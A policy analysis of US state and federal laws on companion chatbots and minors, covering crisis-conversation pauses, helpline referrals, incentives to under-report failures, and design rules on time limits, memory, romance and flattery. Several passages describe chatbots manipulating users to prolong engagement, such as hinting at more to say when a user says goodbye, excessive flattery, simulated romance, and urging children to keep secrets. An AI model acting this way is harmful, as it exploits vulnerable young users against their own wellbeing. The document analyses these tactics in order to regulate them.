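In 2026, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin proposed the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act. It originally called for operators to pause a conversation for 20 minutes when a user repeated or escalated a statement about self-harm or violence. The version amended in April, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), instead has operators stop the conversation until a person has read it.

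The bill applied to any "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicated an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Operators would have had to judge this from context, not keywords alone. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have displayed the national 988 crisis line and warned the user that a second one would pause the conversation. If the operator detected a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have stopped replying until one of the operator's employees or agents had read the statement in context, chosen a response under the operator's published policy and recorded the reasons.

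Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill. Two Assembly committees approved it 14–0 and 16–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026). In the *Bill Analysis* from the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, staff recommended supporting the bill.

In June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. CCIA (2026) argued that human review and reporting could threaten the privacy of people discussing sensitive subjects, that the definition could cover speech unrelated to a crisis, and that fixed wording would stop companies from following new clinical advice.

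The objection about wording is a good one, because the bill required every message to make several points, including that many people feel relief after a short conversation with a crisis counsellor. If research later showed that a different message worked better, companies would have had to keep using the old one until the law changed. The privacy objection is weaker, because the bill would mainly have required a kind of review that OpenAI's staff already do.

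A large company could have managed the reading. If one in five of Detector A's flags were followed by a second flag within 72 hours, there would be about 420 pauses per million conversations, which would take about 70 hours to review at ten minutes each. Overnight staffing is harder, especially for a small company. The bill set no deadline for the review, so a teenager who wrote at midnight might have waited until the office opened.

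The pause would also have given operators a reason to detect fewer crises. Each detection could silence the chatbot, irritate the customer and require the operator to pay a reviewer, while a missed crisis would have no consequences for the operator unless somebody found out. A company could have saved money by raising its threshold for flagging a crisis, and the bill contained no measure of recall (the share of real crises detected) that would have exposed this.

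Users might have adapted as well. A 15-year-old who had just read that another suicidal statement would stop the conversation might avoid making one. The chatbot would then keep talking to a suicidal child whose messages had become harder for the classifier to recognise.

The bill's reporting rules were better than SB 243's. Operators would have had to document every crisis expression they detected, what they did about it and how long each pause lasted, and report this to the Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 2028. The office could then have seen how long people waited and how often a pause ended with a cancelled account.

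The bill passed the Assembly in May, but Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings on it cancelled in June, and it was still in the Senate in early July. The deadline for passing bills was 31 August, so it has almost certainly lapsed. Adam's Law, which passed at the end of August, requires neither a pause nor human review of a crisis conversation.

### Do referral messages help?

Pellerin's bill relied on the idea that interrupting someone's brooding and connecting them with a person can quickly make them safer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Didi Hirsch wrote to legislators that timely human intervention can significantly reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. This is plausible and a good reason to want suicidal teenagers to reach a counsellor, but the claim is about people who have already reached one. A teenager who sees a banner must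 also read it, decide to act on it and get through, and most who see it may do none of this.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe some of the reasons why people don't call helplines. Some don't know that helplines exist, and a banner can help them. Others fear that a counsellor will send the police or have them held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Helplines do sometimes call the police when they believe somebody is in immediate danger, and people from minority groups that face more police violence have particular reason to worry. Showing a frightened girl the same number for the tenth time is unlikely to change her mind, but asking what worries her about calling might.

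Clinicians also disagree about how useful it is to sort people by risk at all. Risk can change within a single conversation, so a label can be out of date minutes later. Someone rated low-risk may be hiding suicidal thoughts, and someone rated high-risk may undergo unnecessary treatment after the crisis has passed. These problems are a strong argument against having a chatbot tell users how much danger they are in, which Pellerin's bill would have prohibited during a pause. They are a weaker argument against displaying a helpline, because an unnecessary banner does much less harm than an unnecessary hospital stay.

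Ending the conversation is riskier than displaying a banner. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting somebody off in a crisis may amount to abandoning them, and so may be harmful. A boy who tells a chatbot something he has never told anyone, and then gets no answer, may conclude that he shouldn't have said it. To soften this, the PAUSE Act barred operators from describing the pause as a punishment, but some users would surely have felt punished anyway.

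Adam's Law could have the same effect by accident. By default, it will limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, with no exception for a child who reaches the limit during a crisis. A sensible operator would let such a child still see the crisis message and reach a counsellor after the time ran out.

Whether pausing a conversation is better than continuing it depends largely on what the chatbot would write next. In the crises that Liao, Lim and colleagues simulated, pausing would probably have been safer than most of the exchanges with companion apps. A chatbot that reliably asked about immediate danger and kept steering the user towards a person might do more good by continuing.

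One participant in the consultations for the primer asked whether chatbots could act as "gatekeepers", a role that ordinary people can learn in a short suicide-prevention course. Gatekeepers ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. A chatbot could ask and refer without claiming to be a therapist. Persuading is harder for a companion app, because the character has to convince the user to turn to someone else, while engagement training rewards keeping the user in the conversation.

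A referral can also include more than a phone number. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes a digital safety plan, which users write for themselves to get through moments when suicidal thoughts return. It may suit a teenager who won't call anybody. However, an annual count of referrals would treat an operator that helped a user make a plan and connected her to a counsellor the same as one that only displayed a phone number.

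Operators could test which referrals work without denying help to anyone by randomly showing users a phone number alone, a button that opens a text conversation with a counsellor, or a message that explains what happens when somebody calls. They could then compare how many users in each group contacted the service, and ask willing users how they felt the next day. Contacts alone would be an imperfect measure, since a user who closed the app and went to a parent for help would count as a failure.

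## Rules that change what companies gain from engagement

A company that must report every failure it finds can report fewer by looking less carefully. Whether it does will depend largely on how much each report harms the company and how likely others are to discover the failures it missed.

### When an operator gains by looking less

Suppose a law required an operator to report every child its chatbot had failed and fined it $5,000 for each child reported, the most that Adam's Law allows for a negligent violation. An operator whose chatbot failed 1,000 children in a year would pay $4 million if it detected 800 of them. If it cut its monitoring budget and detected only 200, it would pay $1 million and save on salaries.

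The operator has a financial reason to search only if:

Chance that someone else finds the failure × penalty for missing it > penalty for reporting it + cost of finding it

Suppose outsiders discover two in every 100 failures that the operator misses, and the penalty for missing one is $15,000, the maximum under Adam's Law for an intentional violation. The expected penalty is then $300 per missed case, so a company that cared only about money would not report a failure if doing so brought a $5,000 fine. If the state waived the fine for prompt reports, searching for failures would save the company money whenever finding a case cost less than $300. Audits and test accounts might raise the chance of discovery to one in five, which would raise the expected penalty to $3,000.

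Neither California nor New York reduces the penalty for an operator that reports its own failures. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which Governor Hochul signed in October, allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so an operator that searched its logs for violations would be collecting evidence against itself.

Both states will take complaints from the public, which should make discovery somewhat more likely. Under the June 2026 version of Adam's Law, anyone who reported an incident to an operator could also have seen other people's reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text drops that right, so a parent who complains about a character won't see other parents' complaints about it.

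Publicity can have the same effect as a fine. If newspapers ranked apps by how many incidents each one reported, the app with the best detector might rank worst.

### What other industries do

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a Virginia mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

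Chatbot companies also need to warn one another, because several apps may run on the same open-weight model. If one company finds that the model generates messages telling children to keep secrets during long role-plays, it should tell the others that week. A waiver would suit an operator that finds such a fault early and fixes it. The waiver should cover only the state's fine, so that a family could still sue, and it shouldn't apply if the same fault returns after the operator has reported it fixed.

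Aviation's voluntary reporting is a poor model for companion app executives in one respect, because a pilot who reports a dangerous approach may have to fly it again, while the executives are in no danger from their chatbot. Voluntary reporting would work better for employees than for executives. For example, a moderator who thought her managers were ignoring flagged chats could write confidentially to an outside body.

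An American drug company must report a serious and unexpected adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. It doesn't have to decide first whether the drug was responsible, and a report isn't an admission that it was. The same principle would help with chatbot companies that deny any link between their product and a death. Medical device makers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt. By the same logic, a chatbot operator would have to report that it had failed to refer a child for help, even if the child's sister stepped in before the child was hurt.

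Medical reporting misses many problems, especially when it depends on busy people. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of adverse drug reactions in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1 per cent of their device problems to the FDA. A doctor has to suspect that a drug caused a patient's rash and then find time to fill in a form. A chatbot operator already has the conversation and often a risk score, so it should notice failures more easily, but it also has more to lose by reporting them. The 94 per cent figure is a good reason not to treat the number of reports as the number of failures, but because of these differences it does not predict the under-reporting rate for chatbots.

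American law requires banks to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and can punish them for monitoring too little. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said its automated system had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion, unmonitored over six years.

Heavy penalties for missed cases encourage companies to report almost anything. American banks file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, many of them presumably to protect themselves. A chatbot regulator could reduce this problem by penalising companies for poor detection systems instead of individual misses. It could plant 200 secret test conversations on each app and require the operator to catch at least, say, 80 per cent of them. An operator that caught 180 would face no penalty for missing a real case, while one that caught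 90 would be fined even if nobody had yet been harmed.

### Two sets of design rules

With better reporting, companies would still have a reason to keep children talking. California and New York have tried very different ways of limiting how companies do this.

| Feature | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | No limit |
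| Push notifications | Off, unless a parent turns them on | No specific rule |
| Memory | Off by default, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 | No use of personal matters from an earlier session |
| Relationships | No simulated romance or claim of special understanding | No claim of any personal relationship |
| Flattery | None out of proportion to the context | None |
| Questions about feelings | No specific rule | None that go beyond answering the user |
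| Return visits | No suggestion that the child needs to return often | No specific rule |

California mostly requires "reasonable measures" for the chatbot's own messages, so one flirtatious reply wouldn't necessarily break the law. New York prohibits the features outright for minors.

### Time limits and break reminders

SB 243 required a break reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knew were minors. The reminder would have reached very few of them, since fewer than 2 per cent of ChatGPT's teenage users chat for three hours without stopping. Adam's Law replaces this requirement with the time limits and "usage reminders" at no fixed interval.

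A time limit reduces the profit from additional minutes, so its effect depends on how an app makes money. Suppose a limit cuts a 15-year-old's chatting from four hours a day to two. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an advertising-funded app that makes 0.05 cents a minute would lose $1.80 a month. A subscription app that spends 0.1 cents a minute on computing would save $3.60 a month, provided the family kept paying.

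The best evidence on mandatory limits comes from video games. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and reported in 2023 no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. Even so, their result makes it unwise to assume that a legal limit will reduce use. California's daily limit also applies separately to each operator, so a child who reaches it on one app can switch to another operator's app.

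There is even less evidence for break reminders. OpenAI's figures on chats that stopped after a reminder have no comparison group. Companies could also easily accept a reminder that didn't work, because it would cost them almost nothing.

### Goodbyes and unpredictable rewards

Some rules restrict manipulation that makes users more likely to stay or return. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or asking a child to spend money to keep the relationship going. New York's law prohibits emotional appeals.

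The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support rules of this kind, at least for adults. New York's wording clearly covers "I exist solely for you", but it is much less clear that either law covers the most effective tactic in the experiments, which was to hint that the chatbot had something more to say. Companies have little commercial reason to give up that tactic.

A clearer rule would prohibit a chatbot from giving a minor a reason to stay once the minor says goodbye. Regulators could check this in an afternoon with test accounts. The rule would need a safety exception, because when a suicidal child says goodbye, the chatbot should try to keep the child talking.

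The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) analyzes the bill's July version, which included a duty to take reasonable steps to avoid giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. A second clause covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The enacted law includes neither provision.

Slot machines pay out on an unpredictable schedule, and laboratory animals rewarded this way keep responding at a high, steady rate. A companion app could imitate this by having a character send an affectionate picture after an unpredictable number of messages, between five and 50. The clause would have forbidden that, and so reduced the value to companies of both minutes spent in the app and return visits.

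The clause on unpredictable rewards would have been hard to apply to ordinary conversation, because a language model's replies vary by chance and many apps let users request another version. A boy who keeps requesting new versions until a character writes something tender is getting unpredictable rewards, even if nobody designed them. No experiment has shown how much such rewards increase children's use of chatbots. A narrower ban on randomly awarded pictures, points and unlocked scenes would have been easier to enforce. The engagement clause was even broader, and might have stopped a language-tutoring chatbot from suggesting ten minutes of practice the next day.

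### Romance and messages the chatbot sends first

Simulated romance can bring in money through renewals and purchases, since some apps charge for intimate features. Both states forbid it with minors. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay from teenage test accounts, which shows that a company can already do most of what these bans require. Evidence on the benefits of the bans is indirect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment in adults without detectably improving their emotional health. No trial has measured what happens to teenagers who lose a romantic character, and some would surely look for another.

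A message the chatbot sends first can bring back a user who forgot about the app. In its chatbot guidelines, Meta named retention as a purpose of such messages. The June version of Adam's Law would have blocked push notifications only during specified hours, but the final version turns them off all day unless a parent allows them. That version doesn't clearly cover a new message that waits inside the app. New York doesn't prohibit all first messages, but one that asks "Are you still sad about yesterday?" would break its rules on memory and on unprompted questions about feelings. Nobody has published a measurement of how many extra visits these messages produce among minors, so the case for the rule depends on the companies' stated purpose.

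### Advertising and training data

Two less prominent parts of Adam's Law may do more to change a company's incentives. The law bars operators from using what a child writes about herself to target advertising at her, but they may still show advertisements based on her age, her rough location or a product she has mentioned in the current session. If this cut advertising income from 0.15 to 0.08 cents a minute while computing cost 0.1 cents a minute, the company would lose money on every extra minute and have no reason to prolong the conversation. Cheaper computing could reverse that within a year or two.

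The law also lets an operator use children's personal information only as needed to provide a service the child requested, protect safety, or meet legal obligations. Training a reward model on whether a 14-year-old kept typing arguably falls outside all of these. An operator would probably answer that the training maintains the service, or that it removed the personal details first. If a court rejected those arguments, the clause would prohibit engagement training on children's chats without anyone having to judge whether a particular reply was manipulative.

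### Publishing engagement figures

Neither state requires operators to publish how long minors spend on their chatbots. A useful disclosure would include the median user's time, the heaviest users' time, the share of use after midnight, and whether the company had trained or selected its chatbots to increase any of these.

Disclosure doesn't reduce the profit from a long conversation, so it would affect companies only if parents, journalists, investors or courts responded to it. It could also help a regulator check whether a time limit had worked. The disclosed figures should also cover users whose age the operator doesn't know, because it could otherwise keep some heavy users out of the figures for minors by failing to identify them as minors.

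### A duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It can apply to tactics that nobody has invented yet because it doesn't list forbidden features. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose one on chatbot companies and make them publish the results of child-safety evaluations. The group argues that voluntary promises are unreliable, noting that AI companies have kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

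California nearly adopted such a duty. The digests collected by CalMatters show that one version of Adam's Law required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor. The final version omits that duty and the punitive damages that earlier versions allowed.

Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Suppose that making an app's characters less clingy with minors would lose the company $200,000 a year in subscriptions and prevent $500,000 of expected harm. Under this test, the company should make the change. If it would lose $2 million instead, it could argue that the precaution was unreasonable, even though the revenue came from the behaviour that caused the harm. A statute should therefore exclude income from a harmful feature when counting the cost of removing it.

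The main weakness of a duty of care is delay, because a court usually interprets it after somebody has been hurt. The family must still show that the chatbot contributed. The duty could also discourage monitoring if it covered only risks the company knew about. If it covered risks that a reasonable company would have found, ignorance would be no defence, and each incident report would make the next failure of the same kind easier to foresee.

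States can already use general consumer law in a similar way. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### A ban for minors

Banning companion chatbots for minors removes all lawful profit from their engagement without requiring anyone to decide which replies are too affectionate. The California Legislature came close to such a ban with *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, fearing that its broad restrictions could lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough to get one.

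New York's new law comes closer to banning AI companions for minors than its title suggests. The state's 2025 law defines an AI companion partly as a product that asks unprompted questions about emotions, and the new law forbids asking minors such questions. A product that meets the 2025 definition would therefore break the new law if it behaved the same way with minors. Teenagers in New York may still use chatbots, but those chatbots will have to behave like plain assistants.

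The case for a ban is strongest for apps that sell romance, since a minor would lose little of educational value. It is much weaker for general assistants. A ban would not protect a 14-year-old who enters an adult's birth date and gets the adult product. A duty of care, backed by specific rules on romance, memory and goodbyes, would give the company some responsibility for that child.

### Where the federal bills stand

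As of 30 November 2026, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Congress has several bills it could pass.

In May, a Senate committee advanced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions. The sexual-content offences it would create wouldn't trigger CyberTipline reports. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April. It relies instead on parents, who could set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications, according to Ambrose.

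John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control, aimed partly at unhealthy emotional dependence. In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

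On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. The House had already passed its own package of digital safety bills, which several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act and sent it to the Senate floor. The two chambers still have to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

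A broader Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the draft's wording, the override could replace New York's and California's detailed rules with a general standard.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

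### The case against these laws

Free speech is the objection most likely to succeed in court. Rules about what a chatbot may express look like rules about content, and a duty to report can compel a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warned that SB 243's reporting duty could raise similar problems.

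That case is a better argument against some reports than others. Defining "extremism" requires a company to take a position on a public controversy, while stating how many referrals it issued, or which version of its model sent a sexual message to a 13-year-old, only requires it to disclose a fact about its product. Rules on push notifications and session length are also safer than rules on opinions. New York's ban on "personal opinions" is the most vulnerable, because it could cover a chatbot that recommends one novel over another.

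CCIA (2026) made a related complaint about vagueness when it asked Hochul to veto the New York bill, arguing that companies couldn't tell in advance whether they were complying. Some of the wording it attacked isn't in the signed version, but the final wording on flattery is broader than the phrase CCIA quoted, which concerned flattery that took priority over safety. The law now forbids any "flattery or sycophancy", so even "What a great question!" might be illegal. CCIA also suggested that the ban on encouraging self-isolation could prohibit basic public health warnings. A court would be unlikely to penalise a company whose chatbot told a girl with flu to stay at home, but a cautious company might still block such advice.

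Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum likewise told Levy that several of New York's categories were broad or undefined. The attorney general can write rules to clarify them and should do so soon, because the law takes effect on 1 January. Examples of permitted praise would help more than another definition.

Opponents also fear that the bill would restrict useful tools. CCIA named adaptive tutors, creative writing tools and special-education software that uses emotional engagement to motivate pupils. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version of the bill, the council said the harm would fall disproportionately on poorer students who use AI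 in place of a private tutor.

The law allows much of this. A tutoring chatbot may remember that a pupil has reached quadratic equations, because that isn't very personal. But it probably can't remember that she has dyslexia or panics before tests, which would be a real loss. The exemption for research and technical assistance applies only to chatbots that can't discuss anything else, so it would not cover ChatGPT. California's approach is better here because it lets a parent turn memory on.

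CCIA, a trade group, preferred to protect only children under 13, as the main federal children's privacy law does. That would leave out most of the users these laws concern, and would not have covered Juliana Peralta, Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. CCIA's better point is that a 16-year-old doesn't need the same rules as a seven-year-old.

The Business Council pointed out a contradiction in New York's rules on age checks. They define a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, yet require the operator to check every user's age before offering the restricted features. The state answers that an operator can avoid the checks by leaving those features out. Operators that check ages must offer a method that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous, and must normally delete the data immediately. This reduces the privacy risk, but adults who want a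 chatbot with a personality will still have to prove their age.

Strict rules also carry a serious risk: they may send teenagers to less guarded apps, including foreign ones that ignore American law. After Britain began requiring age checks on pornography sites in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of Apple's British download chart. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded them were children. App stores and payment companies could make unlawful apps harder to find, but they can't remove them all. This risk is a better argument against a total ban than against a rule that removes guilt trips but leaves the app useful.

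Finally, Ambrose warns of a patchwork of state rules, with nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced by August 2026. A company already faces different rules in Los Angeles and New York City on memory, praise and notifications. It could apply the stricter rule everywhere, but this would give New York's legislature great influence over chatbots in Ohio. A single federal law would be simpler, but until Congress passes one, overriding the states would leave children with fewer protections. The states are also producing evidence about which rules work. If teenagers' late-night use fell in California but not in New York, knowing that would help Congress choose a national standard.

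### Who writes the bills

Companies have been trying to shape these laws as well as stop them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that Google was helping to draft state legislation while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies were trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

A short exemption, like the one for research and efficiency tools in New York's 2025 law, could remove a general assistant from a bill that otherwise looks strict. The wording of New York's law doesn't prove that Google or any other company wrote it. Companies also know things that legislators need to hear, such as how well age prediction works. Their suggestions deserve the most suspicion when they change which products a law covers.

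Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's newer law with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the law, stressed that the industry hadn't written it and reported endorsements from more than 300 mental health practitioners in the state. The signed version covers general assistants unless they are limited to a narrow purpose. It also contains some of the loosest wording in any of these laws, and engineers might have helped to tighten it.

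Industry and advocates are less neatly divided than either side suggests. Common Sense Media had worked with OpenAI on the abandoned California ballot measure, and OpenAI supported Adam's Law, as Lecher reported. Adam's Law exempts OpenAI's smaller rivals from audits until 2032, which makes it less likely that OpenAI backed the bill to impose costs they can't afford. OpenAI may have preferred a law it found acceptable to a stricter one, or it may have thought the bill was good. Legislators could make such motives easier to judge by publishing who proposed each amendment, which would also show who asked California to drop the clause on unpredictable rewards.
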